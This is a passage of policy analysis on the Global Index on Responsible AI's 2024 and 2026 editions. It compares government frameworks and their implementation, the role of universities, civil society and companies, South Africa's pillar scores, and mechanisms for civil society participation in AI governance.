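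For the 2026 edition, researchers recorded whether a framework was being implemented separately from whether it existed. They accepted institutions, oversight mechanisms, programmes, standards, monitoring systems, budgets and consultations as evidence of implementation. They found such evidence in 55 per cent of cases where a framework was active, and in 45 per cent of cases in the Global South. A case is one country's framework coverage of one indicator, so a single strategy can account for several cases.

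This evidence supports the 2024 argument much better than the 2024 data did. In nearly half of all cases, a local researcher looked for signs that the government had carried out its framework and found none. Some of those governments may have done work they never published. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because a budget or a consultation could count before anyone had received protection.

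Most new frameworks related to AI are still soft law. Of 215 frameworks, 164 (76 per cent) were non-binding. Counted by case, 78 per cent of framework coverage in the Global South was non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North.

Coverage has grown all the same. The comparison below is approximate, because the two editions included different countries and the team revised its indicators.

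| Subject | 2024 edition (of 138 countries) | 2026 edition (of 135 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy or policy | 54 | 73 |
| Children's rights | 30 | 55 |
| Gender equality | 24 | 55 |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 26 | 47 |
| Labour protection | 33 | 39 |

The number of frameworks on gender more than doubled, but only 24 of the 55 countries showed evidence of carrying them out. For frameworks on children's rights, 27 of 55 did. In the Global South, a country's frameworks covered an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5.

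Labour protection grew least of the five, while 72 countries had frameworks on retraining workers. Governments seem more willing to help people adapt to AI at work than to limit how employers use it. African countries show a similar preference, having carried out about 66 per cent of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability.

In the second edition, transparency and explainability was the strongest indicator, with frameworks in 58 per cent of countries. The weakest result was that only 18 per cent of countries required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. Almost every other protection depends on such disclosure. For example, a person can hardly contest an automated decision about a welfare payment without knowing that an algorithm was involved.

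## What universities, civil society and companies contributed

Two of the three pillars in the 2024 index record what governments did, and the third covers everyone else. Adams and colleagues call the role of universities and civil society "pivotal". These groups did much of the work on subjects that governments neglected, such as gender equality, where they were active in many more countries than governments were. The same data also support calling their role limited, because many countries had no such activity. Their work was also not binding, and a report or workshop can do little for someone whom an AI system has harmed.

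### Who the researchers found

Researchers identified more than 500 universities and other academic institutions, over 400 civil society organisations and over 350 private-sector actors working on responsible AI. That is at least 1,250 in total, or about nine per country. Universities were the most active group in almost every region, followed by civil society.

The totals don't measure the size or quality of the work. A university that held one workshop could count as much as one with a permanent research centre. Universities may also lead partly because they routinely publish their work, which makes it easy for researchers to find.

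Universities worked on different topics in different regions. In Latin America, universities in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Uruguay focused on gender equality. Those in Jordan and Palestine worked mostly on discrimination, data protection, gender and labour rights. Universities in Guyana and Jamaica mainly wrote ethical guidelines and ran training and workshops.

The evidence that non-state actors are crucial is weakest for companies. Adams and colleagues credit only universities and civil society in the ninth of the index's ten main conclusions, and nearly all the report's examples come from those two groups. In Georgia, IDFI found many private AI projects but reported that they often overlooked ethical principles, mainly because no rules required otherwise.

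### Where they did more than governments

In several thematic areas, more countries had initiatives by non-state actors than by government. Adams and colleagues single out four areas in which civil society and universities raised the results:

- gender equality
- labour protection
- bias and unfair discrimination
- cultural and linguistic diversity

Gender equality is the clearest case of non-state actors working on an issue where governments had not acted. In 67 countries, at least one non-state actor was working on gender and AI, while 37 governments had taken action and only 24 had a framework. At least 30 countries therefore had non-state work on the subject but no government action. Researchers counted 54 initiatives led by civil society and 45 led by academic institutions.

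Slightly more than half of the 138 countries, 71, had no non-state work on gender and AI. The other 67 did not have much. Leaving companies aside, they had 99 initiatives, or about one and a half per country. The true average may be higher if researchers could enter only one initiative of each kind, much as they could enter only one government action per area.

Comparing 67 with 37 also favours non-state actors, because a country has one national government but may have dozens of universities and hundreds of civil society groups, and a single initiative from any of them was enough to count. Non-state actors were therefore likely to come out ahead. The comparison is good evidence that people outside government saw a problem that their governments had not yet addressed, but it doesn't show that they did more about it.

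Non-state work in any one area had only a small effect on a country's total score. Full marks for such work on gender equality, for example, could add at most 1.05 points, half as much as a top-scoring framework. Across all 19 areas, though, a strong non-state sector could change a country's rank considerably.

### South Africa's score

South Africa, which ranked first in Africa in 2024, earned half its points from non-state actors. Afadhali published South Africa's three pillar scores, and applying the weights to them gives the total in the official ranking.

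| Pillar | South Africa's score | Weight | Points in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 3.26 | 40% | 1.304 |
| Government actions | 31.50 | 40% | 12.600 |
| Non-state actors | 68.53 | 20% | 13.706 |
| Total | | | 27.610 |

It scored higher on non-state actors than Ireland, Estonia, France, Canada and Australia, which all ranked in the top ten overall. It scored close to zero on frameworks.

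South Africa led Africa because its universities, civil society groups and companies were unusually active. Without the points they earned, it would have scored 13.90, less than Georgia in 60th place, and Morocco, Benin and Senegal would have overtaken it. Afadhali gave the government too much credit by writing that the result made Pretoria the continent's leader in AI governance that respects human rights.

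The second edition gives this kind of strength much less influence, because it counts only civil society organisations, with a weight of 10 per cent. Adams and colleagues say they stopped tracking universities and companies mainly to reduce country researchers' workload. The change removed the group that had been most active in almost every region.

South Africa still had the highest civil society score in Africa in 2026, at 43.73, slightly above that of Norway, which came first overall. But that score added only 4.4 points to South Africa's total of 29.68. With just 10.81 for AI policy, the country ranked 77th. Tunisia is a starker example, with zero for AI policy and a civil society score of 16.04 that added 1.6 points to its total.

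### Civil society and universities elsewhere in Africa

Researchers found non-state actors working on responsible AI in 30 of the 41 African countries covered by the index's first edition, according to an article by the Global Center on AI Governance. The Center says civil society was most dynamic in South Africa, Tunisia, Benin and Morocco.

African organisations gave more attention to cultural and linguistic diversity and to public participation than groups in other regions did. In Senegal, for example, the Polaris Association ran a national youth consultation on AI ethics to support the country's AI strategy. AfroLeadership, a pan-African organisation based in Cameroon, works on data justice and governance.

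The Center argues that African research centres rarely get money for long-term studies, and that global papers on Africa often rely on research from richer countries. The Center is itself an African research organisation, so it has a stake in this argument but also knows the problem first-hand.

The same article credits two foreign-funded programmes, AI for Development (AI4D) and Germany's FAIR Forward, with supporting many of the African initiatives that the index counted. IDRC, the Canadian organisation that funded much of the index, also supports AI4D, so it helped pay for both the activity and its measurement. This doesn't make the counts wrong. However, some of the activity depends on foreign aid budgets and could shrink even if local interest did not.

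The press release for the index's second edition, reproduced by the EU-Africa Chamber, describes African civil society's efforts as focused on awareness, skills and collaboration, with fewer initiatives on accountability and oversight.

### What this work can and cannot replace

Research, training and advocacy do not create enforceable rights. A university can show that a hiring system rejects women unfairly, but it can't order the employer to stop using the system or to compensate anyone. That takes a law and a court or regulator willing to apply it. In the second edition, Adams and colleagues state that civil society cannot substitute for state accountability and needs money, information and official channels to have any influence.

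Some non-state work comes close to the law all the same. The 2024 report by Adams and colleagues includes these examples:

- In India, the Internet Freedom Foundation supported an activist's petition to the Telangana High Court over the unregulated use of face recognition, and the court took up the case.
- In Brazil, the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet, an independent research institute, published a detailed analysis of AI impact assessments that dealt with a bill then under discussion.
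- In the United States, the Algorithmic Justice League studied whether companies could pay outsiders to find harmful bias in their systems, as many already do for security flaws.

The Indian case could have the strongest effect, because a court can issue orders that a government must obey. But the petition could only ask for safeguards, and it was up to the judges whether to order them. The Brazilian analysis could help improve a bill but had no power to make it law. The American proposal depends on companies agreeing to let outsiders test their systems, or on a law requiring them to.

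Independent groups are better placed than governments to expose misuse by the state. The second edition deducts points for harmful government uses of AI based on public evidence. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that cases may go unreported where civil society is weak or information is hard to get. A country with active watchdogs can therefore lose points for systems that would go unpenalized under a more secretive government.

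In 2024, Adams and colleagues advised countries scoring 75 or less to encourage non-state actors or strengthen civil society. But a group that relies on a ministry for its budget may find it hard to criticise that ministry. In the second edition, they call for funding for independent research and public-interest organisations, and warn against relying mainly on the companies whose systems need governing.

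The second edition reports that few civil society organisations anywhere work on AI's environmental impact. It found government frameworks on the subject in only 27 per cent of countries, and non-state actors are not making up for the shortfall.

### Access to government decisions

For the second edition, researchers documented 615 responsible AI initiatives by civil society organisations. That figure can't be compared with the first edition's count of more than 400 organisations, because one organisation may run several initiatives.

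Countries in the second edition averaged about 18 out of 100 for civil society engagement and about 28 for AI policy. At least 13 scored zero for civil society engagement. The two averages come from different kinds of evidence, so they are not strictly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that civil society is strong wherever governments are weak.

At least 70 per cent of the 135 countries had no working mechanism for civil society to take part in AI governance. Adams and colleagues put the number of countries with one at 36 (27 per cent) in their executive summary and at 40 in their detailed findings, and do not explain the difference. The existing mechanisms include seats on advisory or oversight bodies, AI observatories, and a role in auditing the AI systems that public authorities use.

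Of the 73 countries with a national AI policy, 37 consulted civil society while drafting it, but only 25 of the policies provide for continued participation or oversight. Groups consulted on a draft can influence its wording, but problems may appear only years later, when a welfare office or police force starts using an AI system.

A country's score for civil society engagement depends partly on its government. Adeleke and colleagues describe this pillar as assessing what civil society organisations contribute, but one of its five indicators measures whether the government has mechanisms for including them. A country with very active organisations can therefore lose points because its government shuts them out.
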